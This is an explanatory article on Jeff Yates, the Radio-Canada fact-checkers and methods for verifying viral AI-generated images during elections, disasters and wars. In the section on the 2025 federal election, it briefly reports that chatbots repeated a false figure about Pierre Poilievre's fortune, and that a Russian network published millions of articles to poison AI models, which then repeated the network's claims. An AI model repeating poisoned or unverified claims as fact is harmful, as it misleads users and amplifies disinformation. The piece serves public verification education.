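# Jeff Yates on viral AI-generated images and how to verify them

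## Who Jeff Yates is and what he has published on AI-generated images

AI-generated images are pictures that a computer program makes, usually from a written description, and many pass for photographs. They began to spread widely on social media in early 2023, giving fact-checkers a new kind of image to examine. Jeff Yates, a journalist at Radio-Canada, Canada's French-language public broadcaster, had by then covered online disinformation for about nine years. He is a founding member of Décrypteurs, a Radio-Canada team and television programme that check online claims and explain disinformation.

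*Désinformation, microciblage et IA* (2025), a briefing from Obvia, a Quebec observatory on the social effects of AI, defines disinformation as false content that someone spreads to harm or manipulate. Misinformation is false content that someone passes on without that intention. The same fake picture can be both, because the person who made it and a person who forwards it can have different motives. Much of Yates's public advice concerns people who share fake images without meaning to harm or manipulate anyone.

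### Debunking in French

By February 2019 Yates was at Radio-Canada, still working more or less alone. According to the notes to Canadaland's *#264 Quebec’s Fake News Problem* (2019), a podcast interview, English-language media had whole organisations for debunking, while in Quebec "a lot of the work falls to one guy". Yates explained in the interview why he thought it was time to remove the stigma from sharing bogus stories.

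That position has consequences for advice to the public, though this is an inference from it and not Yates's own argument. If sharing a fake marks people as fools, they have reason to defend the post or quietly delete it, and either way the correction doesn't reach those who saw the original. They can admit the error and post a correction if it counts as an ordinary mistake. Advice based on this second view would give people a routine to follow before they share, without treating a wrong guess as proof of stupidity. It suits AI images because a good fake can fool even an attentive viewer.

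The Décrypteurs programme began the same year. In *Facing the information apocalypse*, a 2021 essay for the Trusted News Initiative, an alliance of news organisations and technology companies, Yates described a small operation, with two journalists writing full-time for the web and a larger but "bare bones" team producing a weekly half-hour of television. Readers supplied many of the leads, which gave the team a practical reason not to shame people for being taken in. Before the pandemic, readers sent a handful of emails a day. According to J-Source's *Could a dedicated disinformation beat help address the infodemic in Canada?*, that rose to about 100 a day after March 2020, and the team received 5,230 emails from 4,077 people between March and the end of August. Its Facebook group grew from 10,000 members to 52,000.

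Décrypteurs could not respond to every claim, so Yates wrote in the essay that it chose based on how far a claim had spread and how much harm it could do. A dangerous fake cure might deserve an article before it went viral, while a harmless fake, such as the doctored image of the Curiosity rover on Mars that he cited, might deserve one just because so many people had seen it. Plenty of viral AI images would qualify for the same reason. The policy makes sense for a newsroom, but it means that the team's debunks don't show the overall mix of fakes in circulation.

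Two other points in his essay apply especially to images. The first is that many people see only the headline and the picture, so Décrypteurs wrote its headlines in the form "No, such and such is not true" and put a "FALSE" tag on its illustrations. A debunk of a fake image has to reproduce the fake, and without the tag anyone could copy it from the article and circulate it again.

The other is about language. Yates argued that French Canada had enjoyed some protection because most online falsehoods start in English and take time to translate. Machine translation removed much of that delay during the pandemic. Video also removed it, because people could share foreign footage without translating it, adding only a French sentence about what it supposedly proved. He gave the example of American footage of tanks on trains, which circulated in Western Canada as evidence that the Canadian army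 was about to impose martial law. Yates was writing about real footage with false descriptions, before the boom in image generators, but generated pictures can spread between languages just as easily.

The team has since lost reach on the platform where it built that following. According to Obvia, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has blocked traditional news media on its platforms in Canada since 2023 in a dispute over a federal law known as C-18. The block began in the same year as the first big wave of AI fakes.

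Décrypteurs remains active. In October 2026 it unmasked the person behind one of Quebec's largest disinformation accounts, which had 50,000 followers and made money from invented TikTok challenges and food alerts, according to 106.9 Mauricie's *Un responsable d’un des plus grands comptes de désinformation est démasqué* (2026). A month later, in the media newsletter *Le star-système québécois visé par deux réseaux de désinformation vietnamiens*, White (2026) listed a Décrypteurs item on separating true from false about a widespread computer outage. Yates was writing for Radio-Canada in March 2025, but his exact post at the end of 2026 is unconfirmed. The text of his Radio-Canada articles was not available, so this section relies on Obvia's summary for the one article it discusses and gives no dated list of the AI images he examined between 2023 and 2026.

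### How a written description becomes a picture

An image generator is an AI program, such as Midjourney or DALL-E, that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. The best-known generators of 2022 and 2023 used a method called diffusion. Engineers take a huge collection of captioned pictures and add varying amounts of random speckle, or noise, sometimes until nothing recognisable is left. They then train a neural network to estimate the noise in a picture, given the noisy picture and its caption. When the estimate is wrong, the training software slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. Over very many examples, the network learns how things associated with certain words tend to look, including details such as the sheen on a quilted coat or the way smoke thins out above a building.

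The program starts with pure noise. A text encoder, a network that turns words into numbers, converts the prompt into a form that the image network can use. At each step, the image network estimates which part of the noise to remove so that the result looks more like what the prompt describes. Many systems make this estimate both with and without the prompt, then exaggerate the difference to keep the picture closer to the request. After a few dozen steps, a clean image is left. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so a user can make a dozen versions and publish the best. The program doesn't check the scene against real events. A prompt for a flood in Montreal produces something that resembles captioned pictures of floods and of Montreal, whether or not a flood happened.

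Mila's *Disinformation 2.0 in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an account of a public discussion at the Quebec AI institute, points out that people could already alter images with editing software. AI image generators reduced the skill and time required. Fortune (2023) reported that Midjourney, DALL-E and similar tools were easier to use than earlier ways of making fakes. Chaire Raoul-Dandurand (2023), a research chair at the Université du Québec à Montréal, wrote that competition between the companies offering these tools made the results steadily more convincing. It also noted that private individuals had made the two most famous fakes of March 2023, which showed Pope Francis in a designer coat and Donald Trump resisting arrest.

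Pieuvre (2024), a Quebec news site, reported that researchers led by a team at Google had compiled 136,000 fact-checks from 1995 to November 2023 and found a sharp rise in viral AI-made content from the spring of 2023. They estimated that fake images made with AI had already become about as common as images manipulated by people. The archive is more reliable for the date of the rise than for its size because, like any newsroom's list of debunks, it holds only what somebody thought worth checking. Pieuvre took this to mean that the real problem could be larger. But fact-checkers may also have given extra attention to a novelty, in which case the AI share of the archive would overstate the AI share of what people were seeing.

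Quebecers usually call a deepfake a *hypertrucage*. Statistique Canada (2026) uses the word for misleading AI-generated videos or images, and people also commonly use it for sound recordings and for real material altered with AI. A wholly invented photograph of a fire is a deepfake in this broad sense, even if it shows no real person.

A tell-tale flaw is a visible error, such as a malformed hand or unreadable lettering, that suggests an image came from a generator. Provenance means who made an image and who first published it, when and where. A reverse image search takes a picture and finds other places where it, or a similar one, has appeared. An AI detector is software that estimates from an image's data whether a generator made it. A false alarm occurs when a person or a detector wrongly judges a real photograph to be AI-generated.

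Some generators also add an invisible watermark to their images that matching software can recognise. Lellouche (2026), in *SynthID Detector*, reported that Google DeepMind had opened its watermark detector to the general public that October, and that OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao and Apple were gradually adopting the same watermark. The public had no such shared system to consult in 2023.

### How much AI adds to disinformation

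Yates was worried about disinformation well before image generators became popular. He told J-Source in about 2021 that he had felt "a growing sense of panic" over its effect on society since he began covering it in 2014, and that the pandemic had threatened the information system beyond anything he had imagined. He was talking about false information of every kind, so his remarks don't show how much AI adds to the problem. He also complained that, because so few people in Canada were studying the problem, "we have a very fuzzy idea of what's circulating" and an even fuzzier idea of its impact. Much of the disagreement about AI in Canada's 2025 federal election comes from confusing circulation with impact.

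J-Source also tagged with Yates's name a 2024 article about whether disinformation amplified by AI could sway elections in a year when nearly half the world's population was due to vote. The tag isn't evidence of his view on that question.

On 29 March 2025, less than a week into the federal election campaign, Yates published *Comment la désinformation générée par IA a déjà infecté l'élection fédérale* ("How AI-generated disinformation has already infected the federal election"). According to Obvia's summary, a little-known website called Pierre Poilievre News published AI-written articles full of unverified claims, including, falsely, that Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre had a personal fortune of more than 20 million dollars. Other sites that use AI to produce news picked up the number. Popular chatbots then repeated it and cited Pierre Poilievre News as their source, while the rumour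 spread on social media. A reader who checked the figure with a chatbot could therefore get the same false number back.

The case is about text, so it doesn't show how Yates judges images. It is still relevant to checking them, because five copies of a claim or a picture that all come from the same website are still one source. The loop was not an isolated event. Obvia cites an investigation by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, into a Russian network that published 3.6 million false articles in 2024 on sites that few humans visit, to contaminate AI models. The ten chatbots most used in Western countries repeated the network's false claims 33 percent of the time.

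Nicholas De Rosa, a journalist on the Décrypteurs programme, published a report for Radio-Canada on 6 May 2025, eight days after the vote. According to its title, generative AI had a limited impact on electoral disinformation in Canada. Obvia cites it for the early finding that AI-generated content had probably deceived few voters.

The two headlines contradict each other only if "infected" means "changed the result". Early in the campaign, Yates traced one falsehood from its origin through the systems that repeated it, showing that AI-written disinformation was present and could spread. After the campaign, De Rosa asked how much such material had mattered overall. Yates's case can't answer that, because it doesn't show how many people saw the Poilievre figure and believed it, or how many of those people changed their vote. De Rosa's conclusion is therefore the better guide to the election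 as a whole, while Yates's case better explains how a falsehood comes to look confirmed.

Other Canadian counts of pages and audiences also show that AI-generated material was plentiful, but not whether viewers believed it. During the campaign, a network of Facebook pages advertising deepfaked political content grew from more than 40 pages to 83 in one week, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *The Sources and Response to Scams Using AI and Fake News Websites*. None of the advertisers identified itself as based in Canada. In the summer, DFRLab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* (2025) described YouTube channels whose AI-made videos reached millions before YouTube removed most of them.

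In *Cybermenaces contre le processus démocratique du Canada* (2025), the Canadian government's cybersecurity agency, the Centre canadien pour la cybersécurité, judged that AI tools now play a leading role in political disinformation and in the harassment of politicians. The Munich Security Conference found that AI had a negligible impact on the 2024 elections, contrary to many predictions, and credited laws, company rules and voters' own habits, among other things. Both can be right, since people who spread disinformation may well adopt a tool long before it wins them any votes. The conference also expected greater disruption to come, so its finding applies only to 2024.

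Votes are a narrow measure of harm. Jevin West, a misinformation researcher at the University of Washington, told Fortune in March 2023 that fake images add noise during crises and make people more cynical, so that they "start to lose trust in the system". The specialists in the Reuters Institute's *Will AI-generated images create a new crisis for fact-checkers?* were unsure that the new pictures would create one. West's worry is harder to test than the one about elections, because people can come to doubt real photographs without being fooled by a fake, and a count of deceived voters would miss them.

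## Visual clues, and why an image without flaws may still be fake

The quickest check is to look closely at the picture. In March 2023 that was often enough to spot a fake, and much of the advice people still give goes back to two sets of fakes from that month.

### Donald Trump's arrest and the Pope's coat

On 18 March 2023 Donald Trump announced that he expected to be arrested the following Tuesday. Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, typed descriptions of such an arrest into Midjourney and posted the resulting images on Twitter. The images showed police officers tackling Trump in the street, and later ones showed him in prison. Lajka and Marcelo (2023) reported in *That photo of Trump being tackled by police isn't what you think* that Higgins said he was casually showing how good and how bad Midjourney was at depicting real scenes, and that he strung the pictures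 into a story as he went along.

Higgins said in the text of his posts that AI had made the pictures, but anyone who saved a picture and uploaded it again left that text behind. Lajka and Marcelo found an Instagram post that passed some of the pictures off as genuine and got more than 79,000 likes. The likes don't measure how many people were fooled, since some people will have liked the post as a joke and others will have believed it without liking it.

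A few days later, Pablo Xavier, a Chicago construction worker who withheld his last name for fear of a backlash, used Midjourney to make four pictures of Pope Francis in a white designer puffer coat. "I just thought it was funny to see the Pope in a funny jacket," he told BuzzFeed News, as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Ethics of Creating A.I.-Generated Images of Public Figures*. Snopes, an American fact-checking site, traced the picture to r/midjourney, a Reddit forum for sharing images made with the program. Nobody there needed a warning label, because the forum's name made it clear that the images were AI-generated. People then reposted the images from AI art groups to other sites without that context, as Lopez-Martinez described in *Pope Francis the fashion icon* for CTV News.

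It went viral on Saturday 25 March. CEDMO, a European observatory of digital media, carries the fact-check by the news agency AFP, which got a denial from the Vatican's photographic service on the Tuesday. By then the joke had fooled people whose job is the internet. Sachdev and Doak, writing for the fact-checking company Logically Facts, name the digital culture journalist Ryan Broderick among them. The science communicator Hank Green ran a poll, and according to Poynter (2023), an American journalism institute, the picture had taken in nearly half of the 240,000 people who answered. (Poynter's own writer had fallen for it too.)

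The poll provides the best figure available for either case, but it isn't a survey of the public. The respondents chose to answer, most of them followed one science presenter, and they were reporting whether they themselves had been fooled. The poll does establish that a single picture deceived more than 100,000 people who were willing to admit it.

Poynter judged that the Trump pictures fooled fewer people, though it had no matching poll. One likely reason, unrelated to image quality, is that the arrest of a former president would have led news sites worldwide within minutes, so readers could check any front page. A pope's new coat might get no coverage, so finding none didn't show that the picture was fake. The stakes also felt low, so people had little reason to check.

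### What gave the pictures away

The clues and warnings below come from other fact-checkers, journalists and public bodies, not from Yates, and they overlap heavily. Get Cyber Safe's *Recognize artificial intelligence (AI)*, part of a Canadian government awareness campaign, tells people to look for missing or misplaced body parts, wrong shadows, text that doesn't form real letters, and unusually smooth skin or clothing.

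Hands were the best-known visual clue. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a widely shared AI-generated picture of Trump being arrested shows his right arm much too short and an officer grabbing something closer to a claw than a hand. In the picture of the Pope, his right hand doesn't properly grip the cup it is supposed to be carrying. My Modern Met's *Photo of Pope Francis Wearing a Stylish Puffer Jacket* counted this subtle flaw among the biggest clues.

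Generators had trouble with hands because their training included no explicit rule that a hand has five fingers. The training pictures show hands in fists, in pockets, wrapped around cups and laced into other hands, with anything from zero to ten fingers in view, and the captions rarely mention fingers. A network can learn that fingers tend to appear next to other fingers but still have no reliable way to stop at five.

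The main face was a poorer place to look for errors, because the generator had enormous numbers of photographs of Trump and Francis to learn from. The errors appeared where the face met something else. Trump's head looks pasted onto his neck, and the rim of the Pope's glasses runs into its own shadow on his cheek.

That second error is one of many in which objects merge or end abruptly. The Pope's crucifix hangs from a chain with only one visible side. Higgins pointed out that in some of his pictures Trump is wearing a police utility belt. A diffusion program removes noise until every region looks plausible beside its neighbours, rather than assembling a scene from separate objects, and each part of a half-chain on a white coat looks plausible beside the next. The belt probably has a related cause: photographs of arrests contain police belts, the prompt asked for an arrest, and the program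 didn't reliably match items to the people who should be wearing them.

Small details, such as bystanders' faces and lettering, were distorted most. Stable Diffusion, a generator whose design is public, works on a compressed version of the picture in which each cell represents a block of eight pixels by eight. A second network then expands the result. A bystander's face 40 pixels wide is therefore only five cells across, too few to place two eyes, a nose and a mouth accurately. Midjourney hasn't published its design, but the crowded street scenes Higgins made with it also had distorted faces.

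Lettering is a further difficulty for image generators because a small error that would go unnoticed in a leaf turns a letter into nonsense. The text encoders of the time also handled words as units of meaning and had little information about spelling. A writer at McGill University asked a generator for a photograph of Montreal in 1931 and got street signs that mixed real letters with gibberish. This clue helps with the arrest pictures, which show caps and badges to read, but not with the picture of the Pope, whose coat has no writing on it.

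An overly polished look can be another clue. The McGill writer noticed an "uncanny sheen" on the suit and hair of a generated businessman, and the report on the Trump pictures compared them to staged artistic shots. Developers tend to favour attractive pictures when they train and tune these programs. The step that exaggerates the prompt's effect also pushes colours and contrast towards the typical and away from the drab, badly lit look of most real snapshots. This clue was less useful for Xavier's image, because a new puffer coat is supposed to be shiny.

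Anyone who zoomed in could see all of these errors, but nearly half of Green's respondents were fooled. People don't inspect a funny picture on a phone. According to *Pope AI Image Wearing Stylish Coat Shows The Power Of Artificial Intelligence*, when James Vincent of The Verge explained how to know that the Pope picture was fake, he began with the Midjourney forum rather than a flaw in the image. The picture appeared there beside three alternatives, and Midjourney makes four images for each prompt.

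### When the flaws go away

By July 2023, Pieuvre (2023) was already describing trouble with hands, lettering and backgrounds as something people had noticed at the start of that year. Developers had noticed too, and they trained larger networks on better captions and switched to text encoders that can handle spelling. Users can fix the remaining flaws by hand. The McGill writer observed that anyone set on deceiving people could correct the lettering on street signs with ordinary editing software.

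*Confirmez la véracité d'une image ou d'une vidéo* (2025), a guide sheet from the Scientifique en chef du Québec, Quebec's chief scientist, lists the usual flaws and adds that developers will probably correct them. It says that telling true from false by eye is becoming harder and may be impossible. The researcher Jean-François Godbout and the journalist Pascal Lapointe addressed the same problem at the public discussion hosted by Mila, whose account of the evening says that hunting for flaws is "becoming a waste of time".

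That goes a little far, but looking for visual flaws can also mislead, which is worse than wasting time. An article published by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes an experienced fact-checker who declared a generated image authentic because the hand in it had five perfect fingers. The fact-checker had learned that six fingers mean a fake and wrongly concluded that five mean a real photo. Competent generators also produce hands with five fingers.

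The largest tests of how well people can spot generated images come from online quizzes. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed Microsoft's "Real or Not" quiz, which asked players to judge a random mix of real and generated images. More than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements, and 62 percent were correct, compared with about half for coin-flipping. Players did best on portraits and struggled with natural and urban landscapes, which fits the list of clues above because landscapes lack details such as fingers that can be checked for errors.

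It's hard to say whether the 62 percent figure overstates or understates how well people can tell fakes from photographs. The players had volunteered and knew that some of the pictures were fake, which is more warning than people get while scrolling. But they had no account name, caption or comments to help them. The figure also combines two mistakes, believing a fake and rejecting a photograph, and a newsroom would want to know how often people make each.

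A second experiment gives a reason to expect people to do worse with viral pictures. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) tested 450 generated images and 149 photographs on more than 50,000 people. Participants had more trouble spotting generated images when someone had picked out the convincing ones beforehand. Anyone who posts the best of a dozen attempts does the same, and social media users select again by sharing what looks real. Newer generators have since replaced those used in both studies, so neither gives a success rate for late 2026, though there is no obvious reason to think the rate has gone up.

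### What a clean image is worth

Some invented figures show how quickly a clean image loses its value as evidence. Suppose a fact-checker receives 1,000 fake images and 1,000 real photographs, and 5 percent of the real ones seem to have a flaw because of blur, bad light or an odd pose. The other 950 real photographs look clean.

If a poor generator leaves a visible flaw in 80 percent of its images, 200 of the 1,000 fakes look clean. They make up about 17 percent of the 1,150 clean-looking images the fact-checker now has. Finding no flaw therefore lowers the chance that an image is fake from 50 percent to about 17 percent, which is useful but not enough to justify publishing it.

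If the generator improves until only 10 percent of its images show a flaw, 900 of the 1,850 clean images are fake, or about 49 percent. The chance that an image was fake was 50 percent before the inspection, so the fact-checker has learned almost nothing from finding no flaw, despite looking just as carefully.

In general, if *p* is the share of images that are fake, *d* the share of fakes with a visible flaw and *r* the share of real photographs that seem flawed, the chance that a clean image is fake is

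*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)].

When *d* falls as low as *r*, fakes and photographs look clean equally often, so the result is *p*, the fact-checker's starting estimate. To be any more confident, the fact-checker needs evidence from outside the picture.

Visible flaws also become weaker evidence of a fake as generators improve, though more slowly. With the poor generator, 800 of the 850 flawed-looking images are fake, or about 94 percent. With the good one, 100 of 150 are fake, or 67 percent. The share falls because the good generator produces fewer flawed fakes, while the number of real photographs that look flawed stays at 50.

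The British fact-checking charity Full Fact says in *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI* that it often has to call an image "likely" or "almost certainly" AI-generated because it can't prove this beyond all doubt.

### Real photographs taken for fakes

Mistaking a real image for a fake matters most in a war. In October 2023, X users wrongly labelled a real, graphic image from the war between Israel and Hamas as AI-generated. They did so in a Community Note, a correction that users write and rate, which carries more authority than an ordinary comment. Poynter (2023) reported that month that the note had later disappeared, but some people had already seen it.

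Poynter added that generated images had not been a major factor in that war's misinformation, most of which was real footage from other places or earlier years. A flaw is weaker evidence of a fake when fakes are rare. If the invented example kept the good generator but only 200 of the 2,000 images were fake, 20 fakes would show a flaw, and so would 90 of the 1,800 real photographs. More than four in five of the images that look generated would then be real, so someone checking war photographs for strange hands would mostly flag real ones.

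Viewers can also mistake real photographs for fakes. Many dismissed photographs of Hamas leaders as AI-generated, but the people and the scene were real. The flaws viewers spotted came from software that somebody had used to enlarge the pictures. Such software has to fill in detail that the camera never recorded, and it can smooth skin, smear a background face or turn small print into scribble, the same marks the public has learned to look for in AI-generated images. A visual clue can sometimes show that software altered a picture without showing whether the event happened. Phone cameras that automatically sharpen and smooth every shot make this distinction even harder to draw.

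Wrongly calling a real image fake can clear a guilty party or insult a victim, with no consequences for the accuser. The Mila discussion also raised the problem of people dismissing real events as fake, which is the loss of trust that Jevin West feared in 2023. Teaching people to spot fakes may even add to that loss of trust if they learn only to be suspicious.

### The case for teaching the clues anyway

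Fact-checkers still look for visual clues, and they have decent reasons to. In *International Fact-Checking Day*, written for the April 2026 event of that name, Desmarais (2026) told Euronews readers to look for clues in the image, do independent research and listen to expert fact-checkers.

A little training can help people spot fake faces. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested people on faces from StyleGAN3, an older type of generator. Without training, ordinary participants caught only 31 percent of the fakes, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so they tended to mistake fakes for real faces. Those who had spent about five minutes learning the common errors, such as odd hair or the wrong number of teeth, caught 51 percent. Super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to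 remember faces, caught 41 percent without the training and 64 percent with it. The training therefore brought ordinary participants only to about the level of guessing, even though the trainers already knew this generator's errors.

Checking an image by eye is also free and takes seconds, and not every faker uses the newest program or fixes the lettering. Some leave the generator's logo in the corner, which Get Cyber Safe tells people to check for. A gross error such as a third leg remains strong evidence against a picture presented as an untouched photograph. In the experiment by Kamali and colleagues, people who had longer to look made fewer mistakes, so a list of clues may help partly by getting someone to stop for ten seconds before sharing.

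The lists of clues can also change. *The Human Guide to Detecting AI Imagery*, by AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, is in its second version. It begins with the platform's labels and the post's title, description and hashtags, and then covers the image itself. A reader who had checked those first would have recognized the Pope image on Reddit as AI-generated without examining the fingers.

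The clues most likely to last depend on knowing the subject. The McGill writer's picture of Montreal in 1931 had gibberish on its signs, the sort of error that developers have been fixing. The writer also objected that a tall skyscraper was clearly out of place and that anyone who had been to Montreal would know the picture showed a different city. A better generator could draw the skyscraper more realistically, but it would still be out of place.

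## Tracing an image to its source, with examples from disasters and wars

Yates was checking viral posts against outside evidence years before image generators became popular. In May 2016, when a wildfire burned through Fort McMurray, Alberta, he was writing a debunking blog called Inspecteur viral ("the viral inspector") for the Montreal newspaper Métro. Facebook users had shared a meme about the fire almost 19,000 times in 24 hours. Its message was that Ottawa spent freely on Syrian refugees but would only match Red Cross donations for the people of Fort McMurray.

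In *No, the federal government is not spending more on Syrian refugees*, Yates checked the claim against federal disaster aid rules. Ottawa must pay half of a province's costs above $3 per resident, and 90 percent above $15. With 4.1 million people in Alberta, the 90 percent rate applied to everything over about $62 million. The province's 2013 floods had already cost Ottawa $1.4 billion. The matched donations were therefore a small addition to what the federal government was required to pay.

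That debunk dealt with a false claim about money. Another post about the same fire relied on a dramatic photograph of a water bomber flying low over a burning forest. More than 1,500 people shared it, but rabble.ca, a Canadian news site, reported that Antonio Grambone had taken the photograph in Salerno, Italy, in 2012. Because the photograph was real, someone had to find out where it came from; looking for malformed hands or running an AI detector would not have helped.

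Fact-checkers and public bodies teach a fairly standard set of checks for tracing an image to its source. The recommendations below are theirs, not Yates's, though his work includes examples of some of them.

### Pausing, then looking for the first post

The first piece of advice, which Mila includes in its account of the public discussion, is to pause and check the source before sharing. This gives better evidence time to appear. But when the post is a warning, someone living near a wildfire can't always wait for a fact-check. For emergencies, fire officials in the Northwest Territories sensibly recommended going to official sources and local media, according to CBC News' *N.W.T. fire officials warn of AI-generated images, misinformation circulating online*.

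The next step is to find the earliest post and its author. In a training presentation, AFP calls this more essential than ever and gives the examples of an AI-generated image that an artist had made as satire and a fake recording of the French president, Emmanuel Macron, that first appeared on a parody account. In both cases, people could tell from the original account that the content was not real, without analysing the file.

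Finding the first post usually means searching for distinctive words from the caption, looking for an account name in the corner of the picture, and following reposts back by date. Yates did something similar with text in March 2025, tracing a false figure for Pierre Poilievre's fortune to one obscure website.

Tracing an image to its first post can reveal that it was made with AI, but the creator may not disclose this until later. On 31 July 2025 a self-described "digital creator" posted a picture on Facebook with a caption about the Drought Hill wildfire near Peachland, British Columbia. The next day the creator added a disclaimer that AI had made the image and that it was for "illustrative purposes only", according to the St. Albert Gazette. Anyone who traced the picture before the disclaimer was added would have found only a caption about a real fire, and screenshots taken before then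 would still show the original wording.

Fact-checkers can also stop this check too early, because the oldest copy they find may have been copied from a private group or a deleted account. And an author who wants to deceive people won't label the image. Even then, finding a name is useful, because a fact-checker can ask that person for the original file, the exact location and the pictures taken just before and after.

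### Reverse image search and old footage

A reverse image search does part of this tracing automatically. The software turns a picture into numbers that summarise its shapes and colours, then looks for close matches in an index of pictures from the web. HabiloMédias (2025), a Canadian media-education organisation, explains that users can copy the image's link or save the file, then submit it to a service such as TinEye. On a phone, Google Lens does the same job. To trace a video, people usually search for several still frames from it.

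Finding a copy of a picture that predates the event is close to conclusive, because a picture that was online in 2012 can't show a fire in 2016. The checker only needs to confirm that the old page's date is genuine and that the two pictures are the same.

Other search results are weaker evidence. The chief scientist's guide, published by Quebec's research-funding agency (FRQ, 2025), recommends the search for learning where and when an image was taken. But the search only finds where and when copies appeared, so the checker still has to open the pages and look for a photographer's credit. HabiloMédias tells readers that an image is probably real if it appears on reliable news sites. That's a fair rule as long as they read the article, since the site may be showing the image to debunk it.

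Finding no match is little evidence of whether a picture is real, because neither a generated image nor a real photograph has earlier copies if it was made this morning. Old pictures are easier to catch. Anyone who reuses one from an earlier war has normally found it online, so a search engine has had years to index it. A generated image becomes just as easy to catch once somebody recycles it for a second disaster. People can make the match harder to find by cropping the picture, flipping it or adding a filter.

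Reusing old footage is common because it costs nothing, needs no software and shows real events. Most viewers can't tell one burning forest or shelled apartment block from another, so a new caption is enough to mislead them. Poynter's report on the 2023 war between Israel and Hamas, excerpted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading*, ranked such footage ahead of generated images. It mentions clips from Syria and Turkey, and a video from an earlier conflict in Gaza. The Gaza video is the hardest of these for a viewer to question because only the date is wrong.

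People used the same trick during the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Marisha Goldhamer, who heads AFP's digital investigations in North America, described two examples in CP24's *Misinformation, AI images related to Iran conflict spreading online* (2026). Footage said to show an explosion at an Israeli nuclear facility was from Ukraine in 2017, and a clip said to show a strike by an Iranian plane came from a video game. The game clip is harder to trace with a reverse image search because each player's recording is slightly different. There may be no earlier copy of that exact scene, so the checker may have to recognise the game.

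By then, though, researchers had identified an unprecedented number of misleading AI-generated images in the Iran war, including images of bombings and captures of soldiers that never happened (Medicine Hat News, 2026). Nobody seems to have counted recycled footage on the same basis, so we can't tell whether AI fakes outnumbered it. But the record number does mean that Poynter's 2023 ranking is no longer a safe guide to what a war picture is likely to be, and that fact-checkers should worry more than they did then when a search finds nothing.

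Finding a photograph's true origin doesn't prove what its caption claims, which needs its own evidence. While at Métro, Yates also examined a photograph of migrants that Ezra Levant, the founder of the right-wing outlet The Rebel, had tweeted, implying that Muslim men don't help women with children. A reader had sent Yates a French chain email that used the same photograph as proof that women are slaves in Muslim culture. The caption was the problem in both languages. Yates's verdict is clear from the title of his article's English version, *So Ezra Levant owes these seven migrant men an apology*.

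### Other witnesses

When a search finds nothing, the best remaining check is usually whether anyone else saw the event. On 22 May 2023, a picture spread on Twitter that appeared to show black smoke rising beside the Pentagon, the headquarters of the US armed forces. The Russian state outlet RT was among those that posted it, according to Chaire Raoul-Dandurand. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, briefly fell 0.3 percent, or roughly 100 billion dollars based on the index's value at the time.

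The picture was new, so it had no history to find. But the Pentagon is in a busy suburb of Washington, next to major roads, and thousands of people work there. Witnesses to a real explosion would have filmed dozens of phone videos from different angles within minutes. Dawn's *Fact check* (2023) pointed out that no local people had posted other pictures.

The absence of other pictures is stronger evidence of a fake in a busy place than in a remote one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a real explosion at the Pentagon had a 1 in 100 chance of leaving no second picture after half an hour, while a real fire in a remote forest had a 60 in 100 chance. A fake event never produces a real second picture. If a fact-checker starts by giving each image an even chance of being real, then after half an hour without a second picture, they should lower that chance to about 1 percent for the Pentagon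 explosion and about 38 percent for the forest fire.

The local fire department then denied the explosion. West Hawaii Today (2023) quoted the department's post, which said there was "NO explosion or incident" at or near the Pentagon, and reported that a spokesperson had confirmed the post was authentic. Denials need to be checked too, because an account that looks official can also be fake. The Pentagon also denied the explosion to AFP.

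News organisations were more cautious about how the picture was made. Michigan Public's *Fake viral images of an explosion at the Pentagon were probably created* (2023) used "probably" in its headline when attributing the images to AI. This caution was right and did not weaken the debunk. Readers needed to know that nothing had exploded, which witnesses and the fire department could establish whether the picture came from a generator or editing software. The debunk's weakness was its timing, because the market had moved before the denial could reach everyone who had seen the picture.

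A generated picture from October 2023 was much harder to disprove this way. It showed a baby crying under rubble, and people shared it as a photograph from Gaza. Many witnesses could confirm the bombing of Gaza, and children really were trapped under buildings there, but neither fact showed that this baby existed. Anyone near the Pentagon that morning could contradict the picture of it, but the picture of the baby had no street, date or name attached, so no witness could rule it out.

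To check a picture like that, it helps to ask who took it. News photographers take many frames of a scene, and agencies file them with a credit, a place and a date. A close-up of a child in a disaster deserves suspicion if it is the only frame and has no credit, though a frightened relative with a phone might also take just one. Debunking the picture gives no reason to doubt the credited photographs of children whom the bombing killed or injured.

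### Place, date and weather

Comparing a picture with what is known about its supposed setting takes longer. Fact-checkers match buildings, road markings and hills against satellite images and street-level photographs, and compare shadows and weather with the time in the caption. CKOM, a Saskatchewan radio station, published advice on disaster images that begins with a simpler question, whether the event is likely to have happened in real life.

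A clear mismatch is strong evidence. The BC Wildfire Service rejected two generated fire pictures in 2025, including the one of Drought Hill, because they didn't accurately show "the terrain, fire size, or fire behaviour". Few people other than those fighting the fire could have made that judgement. AFP gives an example that needs no expertise, a blue French stop sign. It also suggests using press coverage as a reference. If a picture shows two heads of state meeting, journalists will have filmed the meeting, and anyone can compare the clothes and the room.

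A match proves less than a mismatch. A picture with the correct skyline is consistent with the city, but it could be ten years old, or someone could have used an AI generator to add flames to a real photograph of the street. Weather is weaker evidence still, because many days are cloudy and the nearest weather station may be on the other side of a mountain. Some pictures, such as an orange flash in a night sky, contain almost nothing to compare.

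### Asking the people shown

The last check is to ask whoever would know. After people evacuated Fort Providence, in the Northwest Territories, because of a nearby wildfire, a post about the community included an AI-generated image of flames approaching houses. The territory's fire service replied that the image "does not reflect current conditions" and called the post "sensationalized slop". Evacuees couldn't go back and look, so this was the fastest reliable answer they could get.

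How reliable such an answer is depends on what the person or institution stands to gain. A fire service has little reason to hide a fire from the people it is evacuating, but an army may well deny that a missile hit its base, and a politician may deny that an embarrassing photograph is genuine when it is. The denial of the Pentagon explosion was convincing partly because it came from both a county fire department and the Defense Department, and because no passers-by reported an explosion.

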